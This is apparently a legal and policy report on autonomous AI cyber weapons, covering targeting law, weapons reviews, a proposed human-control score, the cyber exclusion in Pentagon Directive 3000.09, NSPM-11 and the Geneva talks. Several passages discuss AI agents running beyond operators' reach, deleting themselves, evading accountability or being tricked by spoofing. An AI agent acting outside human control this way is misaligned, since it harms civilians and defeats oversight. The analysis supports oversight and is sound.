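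Past data could mislead targeting software. Margulies describes a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well only because their risk was so high that doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Military software could make the same mistake if officers had approved attacks on clinics' servers only after confirming that a backup existed. The software might infer from the records that such attacks do little harm, and then attack a clinic that had no backup.

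The duty to take precautions requires an attacker to do what is feasible to check the target, to choose the method that spares civilians most, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. In this case, the software could perhaps have disabled only the unit's part of the server, or copied the clinic's records first. Margulies argues that more precautions become feasible as technology gets cheaper, so a check that is impractical today may later become a duty. The duty to call off an attack is especially hard to meet with an agent hidden in a disconnected network, because if no officer can reach the agent, it has to detect by itself that it should stop.

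### Whether disabling a server is an attack

Most of these rules apply only to an "attack", and lawyers disagree about whether disabling a computer without physically damaging it counts as one. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) sets out four positions. The table applies them to the shared server, assuming nobody could expect the clinic's patients to be hurt.

| What makes it an attack | Server is down until its software is reinstalled | Server needs a new circuit board | Records are deleted but the server keeps running |
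|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or physical damage | No | Arguable | No |
| Loss of function that requires new parts | No | Yes | No |
| Any disabling of the system | Yes | Yes | No |
| Also the loss of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Supporters of a narrow definition of "attack" can point out that war has always disrupted civilian life, as when armies jam radio signals, and that a broad definition would turn trivial interruptions into attacks. Their opponents can reply that the treaty definition of a military objective covers "neutralization" as well as destruction, so its drafters were thinking of more than physical damage. A clinic that loses its records also suffers much the same harm whether the disk is broken or erased. States did not settle the dispute in 2025, according to the Lieber Institute.

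Under the narrowest definition of "attack", software could shut down thousands of shared servers without anyone having to assess proportionality. A general duty to take care to spare civilians would still apply, but it is much vaguer. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war says that even minor cyber operations should not inconvenience civilians unnecessarily. Margulies treats this as support for a legal duty, while critics regard it as American policy.

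### Whether a person must choose each target

Governments have discussed human control over weapons at the United Nations for years, but lawyers still disagree about what existing law requires. Some think a person must assess each target. The treaty rule on precautions is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. Nobody can check a server that the software has not yet found, or weigh the harm to a clinic they don't know about. Roff and Moyes, in a 2016 briefing cited by Nayak and colleagues, take human control to mean that people deliberate over each attack. Other critics object on moral grounds that machines have no compassion and that leaving targeting to them could weaken respect for human life.

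Lawyers on the other side reply that no treaty says a person must pick each target. A commander who orders an attack on a tank column doesn't choose every tank. In their view, the attack has to be lawful, and the commander has to know the weapon and the surroundings well enough to expect that it will be. Nayak and colleagues also cite the researcher Ekelhof, who found that people exercise control throughout the planning of an attack, not just when the weapon is fired. An officer's approval doesn't make an attack on the clinic's server lawful if the officer approved it because of a misleading score.

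When an attack must be assessed, and by whom, depends on what counts as one "attack". If releasing the software is a single attack, a commander can assess the whole operation beforehand, but if disabling each server is a separate attack, a person or the software itself has to assess every one. The treaties don't settle which interpretation applies to software that may run for weeks.

The second view fits the wording of the treaties better, but its requirements can be hard for a commander to meet. They are fairly easy to meet when the software can act only inside the network of one military base, because the commander can find out roughly what is there. With an inferred target, the commander may not know whether the software will choose a server, a bank or an internet provider. In that case nobody can weigh the civilian harm in advance, so the attack would be lawful only if the software's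 own assessment counted under the law.

### Reviewing software that changes

A weapons review is supposed to catch legal problems before anyone uses the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own rules.

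Nayak and colleagues report that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. States don't have to publish their reviews, so some may have done so in secret. The need for such reviews is growing. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* notes that Australia is investing in autonomous cyber capabilities that use AI, and that it must use them in line with international law.

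Lawyers can study a program like Stuxnet line by line because its code stays the same after release. But an agent may get a new AI model, learn from its last operation, or write new code for each device, as ECHOTRIBBLE's tailored copies might. Article 36 doesn't specify how much software has to change before it counts as a new weapon. A correction to a menu doesn't matter, but a new model that chooses different targets should require another review.

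Testing every version would take a lot of work. Suppose lawyers want 95% confidence that the software picks an unlawful target less than once in 1,000 attempts. The software would have to pass about 3,000 realistic tests without a mistake, because software that failed once in 1,000 attempts would still have a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the developer changed the model every month, someone would have to repeat the tests each time. Even then, the results would be weak evidence of how the software would behave on networks that differed from the ones in the tests.

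Reviewers could instead approve a set of limits, such as the networks the software may enter and the kinds of damage it may do. Any change that might take it outside those limits would need a new review, and the software would not learn from operations between reviews. Margulies recommends regularly checking how such software has performed in the field, which would help catch problems the tests missed.

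Nayak and colleagues propose a review panel with at least one independent expert on AI governance and one specialist in the law of war. The state would give the findings to the International Committee of the Red Cross within 90 days of the weapon being ready. As worded, the proposal seems to let a state use the weapon before any outsider sees the findings, and it sets no rule for when changed software needs another review.

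### Who is responsible for the software's choice

A state is legally responsible for the acts of its armed forces, and Nayak and colleagues point out that this remains true whether a person or a machine carried them out. If the attack on the shared server was unlawful, the country with the port is responsible for it.

It is harder to hold a state responsible when it works through a private group. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required the state to have "effective control" of the specific operation, and held that financing and equipping the rebels, and even selecting their targets, was not enough. A government might therefore give private hackers a list of targets without becoming legally responsible for everything they did.

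Individual guilt is the bigger problem, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and the officer who released the software may not have known that it would attack a clinic. An officer who knew that the software often attacked clinics and released it anyway would be much easier to prosecute. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but only if a subordinate committed one. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has therefore argued for "war torts", which would hold a state responsible for the harm its autonomous weapons cause even if no individual had the intent that a crime requires.

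The law protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities, so civilians who launch attacks may lose that protection. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) applies this rule to volunteer hackers such as the IT Army of Ukraine, whose online channel had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022.

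Under Red Cross guidance, a direct participant must cause the harm "in one causal step", or perform an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that causes it. A hacker who launches an attack with code written by AI takes a direct part, as does one who approves each step an agent proposes. In a third scenario, a hacker tells a team of agents to find and exploit flaws in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, then walks away. The agents choose machines and methods themselves over the following hours or days.

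Saito and colleagues argue that the third hacker fails both tests. Too many decisions come between the launch and the harm, and no other people are carrying out a joint operation that the hacker could be part of. The law would then treat the hacker like a weapons scientist, who contributes only indirectly and whom the enemy may not attack. They say a mine or a worm is different because the person who released it had already fixed the rules it would follow.

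To show where problems start, they propose five levels based on how much the person specified at launch. The levels roughly match the kinds of target in the port example.

| Level | What the person specifies | Closest kind of target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target, the method and every step | Named |
| 2 | The target and the type of method | Named |
| 3 | The target | Named |
| 4 | A class of targets, or an area in which to look for them | Described |
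| 5 | An objective | Inferred |

Saito and colleagues put the third hacker at level 5 rather than level 4, where they think the existing rules still work. But the order seems closer to level 4, because the hacker named the logistics provider. The hacker also knows far more about the victim than someone who lays a mine, and a court could reasonably treat the launch as direct participation in hostilities.

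Their argument is stronger for an open-ended order, such as one to disrupt an army's fuel supply by any means. It also gives hackers a bad incentive, since vaguer orders may strengthen their claim to civilian protection. It is also unclear how long the hacker's participation in hostilities would last. If the agents run for a month, the enemy might be allowed to attack the hacker throughout that month or only during the few minutes it took to launch them.

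One proposal is for companies that host AI agents to record how much each user specified. Its proponents admit that this would miss hackers who run agents on their own computers. But an army could keep such a record for every weapon it released, so investigators could see who had decided what.

### A proposed score for human control

Nayak and colleagues propose a numerical test for control, which they used to score Stuxnet and NotPetya. They rate a system from 0 to 1 on how well its users understand it, can predict its targets, can override it, have time to intervene, and can audit it afterwards. These ratings count for 25%, 25%, 30%, 10% and 10% of the total. The system has to reach a threshold that depends on the target:

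threshold = (1 − *w*)π + *w*(1 − 1/*R*)

Here *w* is the weight given to the power to override, π is the probability that the target is civilian, and *R* is the required ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. With *w* = 0.3, π = 0.85 and *R* = 15, the threshold is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × (1 − 1/15), or 0.875. If the target is certainly civilian, the threshold rises to 0.98.

The weights, the ratings and the value of *R* are illustrative, and Nayak and colleagues note that no court has adopted a ratio of 15. They rated 11 real operations, and none scored higher than 0.66. An imaginary defensive system with a legal review and a stop switch scored 0.91. When three copies of an AI model repeated the ratings, the imaginary system scored 0.80 to 0.82, which is below 0.875, so it is uncertain whether any practical system would pass.

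The finding that every real operation fails also depends on the assumption that the target is probably civilian. By the same formula, Stuxnet's score of 0.44 would be enough to pass if the chance of a civilian target were below about 23%. It is debatable whether the chance was that low at Natanz, but the example shows how much the result depends on this assumption.

The formula also fits the law poorly in places. A system with perfect control would score 1 and pass even if its target were certainly civilian, although the law forbids that attack however good the controls are. A single probability that a target is "civilian" cannot describe the shared server, because the attacker may be certain that it serves both the enemy unit and the clinic. It is also unclear why a ratio of military advantage to harm should determine how good an override has to be.

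A high total score can also hide a serious weakness. A system with perfect ratings for everything except override, rated 0.60, would score 0.88 and pass, even though the formula assumes an override rating of at least 0.93. Nayak and colleagues therefore say reviewers must check each rating separately.

They would also write the score into a treaty. A state would be responsible for harm from its autonomous cyber weapon unless the state could show that the weapon had scored above the threshold and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. This might excuse a state whose high-scoring weapon malfunctioned, even though existing law would probably hold that state responsible.

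The score is most useful as a list of questions for a weapons review, especially about whether anyone can stop the software. It heavily penalizes fast defensive systems because they often have no real-time override. Nayak and colleagues leave open whether these systems need a separate threshold. A lower threshold would be reasonable for software that only blocks traffic on its own network, since an administrator can undo a mistaken block. It is much harder to justify for software that disables servers abroad.

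## Rules on autonomous weapons and their treatment of cyber

The laws of war and weapons reviews apply to weapons of every kind. Governments have also tried to write rules specifically for weapons that choose their own targets. The main American rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, excludes cyber weapons. The widest international attempt is a series of United Nations talks in Geneva, where governments have not agreed on whether to cover cyber weapons.

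### What the Pentagon requires of other weapons

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not say what level is appropriate. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, American diplomats said the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where a weapon operates.

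Even Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told reporters in 2026 that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that updated the directive in 2023, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that no such requirement exists. The directive's text supports him, because it sets out how a weapon that selects targets without an operator can win approval.

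The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must also finish its attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the limit on area was new in 2023, and concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The update also softened the requirement that testing and training "ensure" a weapon works as expected. They now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will.

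Most weapons that select their own targets need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military starts using them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. If engineers later change the weapon's algorithms or intended targets enough to take it outside the approval, it must go through both reviews again. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

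Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch has urged the department to make the reviews transparent and to limit the waivers.

### Why the Pentagon left cyber out

The 2012 directive did not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations." The 2023 version excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities," an exclusion that is at least as broad.

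In January 2023, Horowitz told reporters that other policies already governed how the department develops and uses cyber systems, so it saw no need to add a cyber requirement "at this time," according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. He did not name those policies in the published remarks.

There are other arguments for treating cyber separately. A geographic limit makes sense for a drone, but a single company's network may include servers in six countries. Developers may also have to change a cyber weapon every few weeks as the target's defences change, and two rounds of senior review for each large change would be very slow. These are good reasons for different rules, but they don't explain why the Pentagon's main policy on target selection doesn't address cyber weapons.

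Critics objected to the exemption from the start. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* warned in 2012 that it gave military programmers more freedom to automate attacks, and that mistakes could go unchecked. The article pointed to Plan X, a programme for planning cyber operations, for which DARPA had just asked bidders how planners could mark actions "that could be autonomously executed without operator monitoring", and how a mission could continue by itself if communications failed. Under the directive, a physical weapon has to do almost the opposite, and stop or ask an operator when it can't complete an attack as intended.

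Nextgov slightly overstates the exemption by describing it as permission for less human control. The exemption only means that this directive doesn't set the level of human control, so whether people have less control depends on what the other policies require.

### What would happen if the directive covered cyber

Deleting the exclusion might not send many cyber weapons to senior review. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the directive's categories depend mainly on what the operator decides. They therefore fit the programs in the port example and even a crude worm.

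| Program in the port example | Likely category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Disables a server that an officer named, as soon as the next break-in begins | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Disables whatever a break-in seems to come from | Autonomous | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| Disables every machine that has the group's break-in tool | Autonomous, because a type of target is not a specific group | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
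| Works out what to disable to stop the attacks | Autonomous | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

The directive's exemptions could cover many cyber weapons. Weapons that use only "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets" (equipment rather than people) do not need senior review, and a program that shuts down a server arguably fits that description. The exemption refers to a separate Pentagon policy on non-lethal weapons, so Pentagon lawyers would have to decide whether that policy covers cyber weapons. If it does, the Pentagon could include cyber in the directive and still let most programs that choose their own targets skip senior review.

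Another exemption covers supervised systems that intercept urgent attacks on a base or a vehicle. Commanders might argue that it covers an automatic counterattack. That argument would be weak if the counterattack targeted a server in another country, because the exemption is for local defence, and a supervisor must be able to stop the system before it does unacceptable damage.

The general requirements would probably matter more than the review. An operator must have a clear way to switch a weapon off, which would be hard to provide for ECHOTRIBBLE's hidden agents. NotPetya would fail the requirement for limits on time and area, since nobody seems to have set any that worked.

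### Which other rules fill the gap

Some Pentagon rules cover cyber weapons without mentioning target selection. The department's rules on the law of war and on buying weapons call for legal reviews, and the Air Force has had its own instruction on reviewing cyber capabilities since 2011. Reviewers assess whether a weapon is lawful, but these rules don't require three senior officials to consider how it picks its targets.

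The department's 2020 ethical principles for AI come closer. They apply to the Pentagon's AI in general, and the directive reprints them. One principle requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses". Another calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior." Taken literally, this second principle would rule out an AI agent that nobody can reach after release. But the principles are brief and don't specify who must check a cyber weapon against them or what test it has to pass.

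On 5 June, the president signed a newer rule, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is "controllable", defined as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed." The memorandum makes no exception for cyber, so as written it requires more of an AI cyber weapon than Directive 3000.09 does.

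NSPM-11 also cancels a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and the guidance that went with it. The guidance had required extra precautions for uses including malicious software that uses AI to rewrite its own code or spread without human oversight. NSPM-11 also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, since a supplier could otherwise stop an operation halfway through. But this rules out the kind of outside check that Anthropic provided in 2025, when it banned the hackers who were using Claude.

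### The rewrite ordered in 2026

NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. It doesn't mention the cyber exclusion. No revised text seems to have been publicly announced since the deadline passed.

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona worried about the speed. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version of its autonomous weapons policy shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that an adversary might trick a hastily built system into harming an ally or civilians, so that the United States lost access to bases abroad. This warning applies especially to cyber weapons, because spoofing makes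 it much easier to trick a program that counterattacks than a missile.

Most proposals for the rewrite concern physical weapons. A July analysis in Just Security calls on the Pentagon to say how tightly an operator must define a group of targets and where AI agents that plan military operations fit in the rules, but it does not discuss the cyber exclusion. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that finds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would close one gap, because the software that chooses a target is often separate from the drone that hits it. It would still not cover software that attacks computers unless the Pentagon also dropped the cyber exclusion.

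Horowitz was not very worried about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, and that Congress could make a difference by requiring by law that humans make decisions about force. This desire for reliability is a weaker safeguard for cyber weapons, because a program that disables the wrong computer may never be traced to its makers. They therefore have less to lose from a mistake than an army that is embarrassed when its missile hits the wrong building.

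### Who approves an American cyber operation

If the Pentagon's weapons policy doesn't control how a cyber weapon chooses its targets, the rules for approving each operation might. The main rule used to be Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), a secret order that President Obama signed in October 2012 and Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. It required the president to approve any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious property damage or retaliation against the United States. The head of a department could order emergency action if there was no time to ask. This exception still required an official to judge that there was an emergency, so it is hard to apply to software that counterattacks within milliseconds.

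In 2018 President Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Its text is classified, but a Pentagon lawyer said in 2020 that it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. The Biden administration reportedly revised it in 2022 but kept most of the delegation. NSPM-11 is the later document, because the numbering restarted in Trump's second term. Its published text does not change who approves cyber operations, though it calls for a classified annex.

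Delegation moves the decision to a lower-ranking person, but doesn't by itself hand it to software. Even when the president approves an operation, it may be that no person has approved the target. Suppose the defence secretary approves a 30-day operation to stop the group that keeps breaking into the port. If the order names one server, the secretary has approved the target. If it authorises an agent to disable any machine with the group's break-in tool, the secretary has approved a description of the targets. If the order is only to stop the attacks, the agent might disable a whole district's internet provider and still be acting with the secretary's approval.

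To apply a test such as PPD-20's, officials also need some idea of what the operation will hit. An official who applied the test properly would have to treat a very open-ended order as a serious risk, because nobody could show that its consequences would be small. The safest solution is to write limits into the approval, for example by listing the networks the agent may enter and requiring a new approval for any other.

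### What Congress can see

US law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive military cyber operations. It also requires regular notice of legal reviews of cyber weapons. Both notices reach Congress after others have made the decision.

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks argued in 2020 that legislatures already struggled to oversee small, secret military operations, and that more autonomy in cyberspace would make oversight harder. A president needs money and public support to send troops abroad, which gives Congress time and leverage. A cyber operation requires much less money and support. If software can also start a counterattack by itself, two countries could be in a serious conflict before any legislator knows about it.

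Autonomous target selection adds a more basic problem, because officials can only report what they know. Suppose the military releases an agent on Monday and notifies Congress on Wednesday. By Friday the agent has disabled 40 servers in nine countries. If the release counts as the operation, the notice was on time but listed none of those servers. If each disabled server counts as a separate operation, officials may miss the deadline because the agent hasn't reported back, and if it deletes itself, they might have nothing to report.

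The cyber exclusion also keeps some information from Congress. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, contains legislative text requiring the defence secretary to notify Congress of waivers of the directive's review. Cyber weapons don't need that review, so they need no waiver and Congress gets no notice of them under this provision.

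Both chambers of Congress considered changes in 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished in June. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, require a way for people to intervene in or end an attack, and set up a record of failures and near misses. The military would also have to keep the data and logic that a weapon used to select its targets. Keeping these would be very useful for cyber weapons, since investigators could find out why an agent chose a clinic's server. But if Congress also copies the directive's scope, the law will exclude cyber weapons too.

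The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, according to Liang, but is broader in one respect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version calls for guidelines on AI that supports or influences decisions about force, including software for "target development". On a natural reading, that would include a program such as Project IKE, which gives commanders scores for possible cyberattacks. The House Armed Services Committee also put its section on updating the autonomy policy under the heading of cyberspace, next to provisions on cybersecurity, though the heading alone doesn't settle whether the section covers cyber weapons.

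### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

A five-day conference ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to the legal news site Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and objected to the procedure. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

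Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the proposal as it got weaker.

| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
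| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Under the final wording, a group of government experts is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. They could do so, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster bombs did, but countries with large cyber forces could refuse to join.

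It is also unclear whether the instrument would apply to a cyber weapon. Jurist cites United Nations guidance that defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A program that hunts for enemy servers could meet that definition. A draft that the experts discussed in 2025 described a combination of "one or more weapons" and technological components that does the same things, but left open whether software alone could be a weapon. The talks also concern "lethal" autonomous weapons, and most cyberattacks kill nobody. A state could reasonably argue that the word "lethal" excludes its cyber weapons, though another state could reply that an attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people.

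Even a treaty that clearly covered software would be hard to enforce. A requirement for an operator's approval, like the one on Anduril's Altius drone, could be a single setting in a software agent, which a government could turn off in seconds without inspectors noticing. Records of the agent's past target choices would be better evidence than the setting, if governments agreed to keep them and let others see them.

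### Whether there are no legal barriers

No treaty specifically bans software that chooses which computers to attack, and the Pentagon's directive leaves such software out. Using it can still be unlawful, despite a 2020 claim that there are "no legal barriers" to deploying autonomous cyber capabilities. An attack on a clinic's server can break the laws of war whether a person or software chose the target, and a peacetime counterattack can violate another country's rights.

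Even if the directive covered cyber, it would not be much of a legal barrier, because it is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite and the deputy secretary can partly waive. By the standard of the 2020 claim, the United States also has hardly any special legal barriers to autonomous drones.

The directive requires named officials to review non-cyber weapons at two fixed points. Before development, they check how the weapon will select targets and whether there are plans to test it. Before the military starts using it, they check the test results. A commander using a cyber weapon still has to obey the law, but no public rule specifies which official must check the software's choice of targets, what evidence is enough, or what must happen when the software changes. Classified rules may cover some of these points. If they do, the Pentagon could publish the parts about target selection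 without revealing how any weapon works, much as it already publishes Directive 3000.09.
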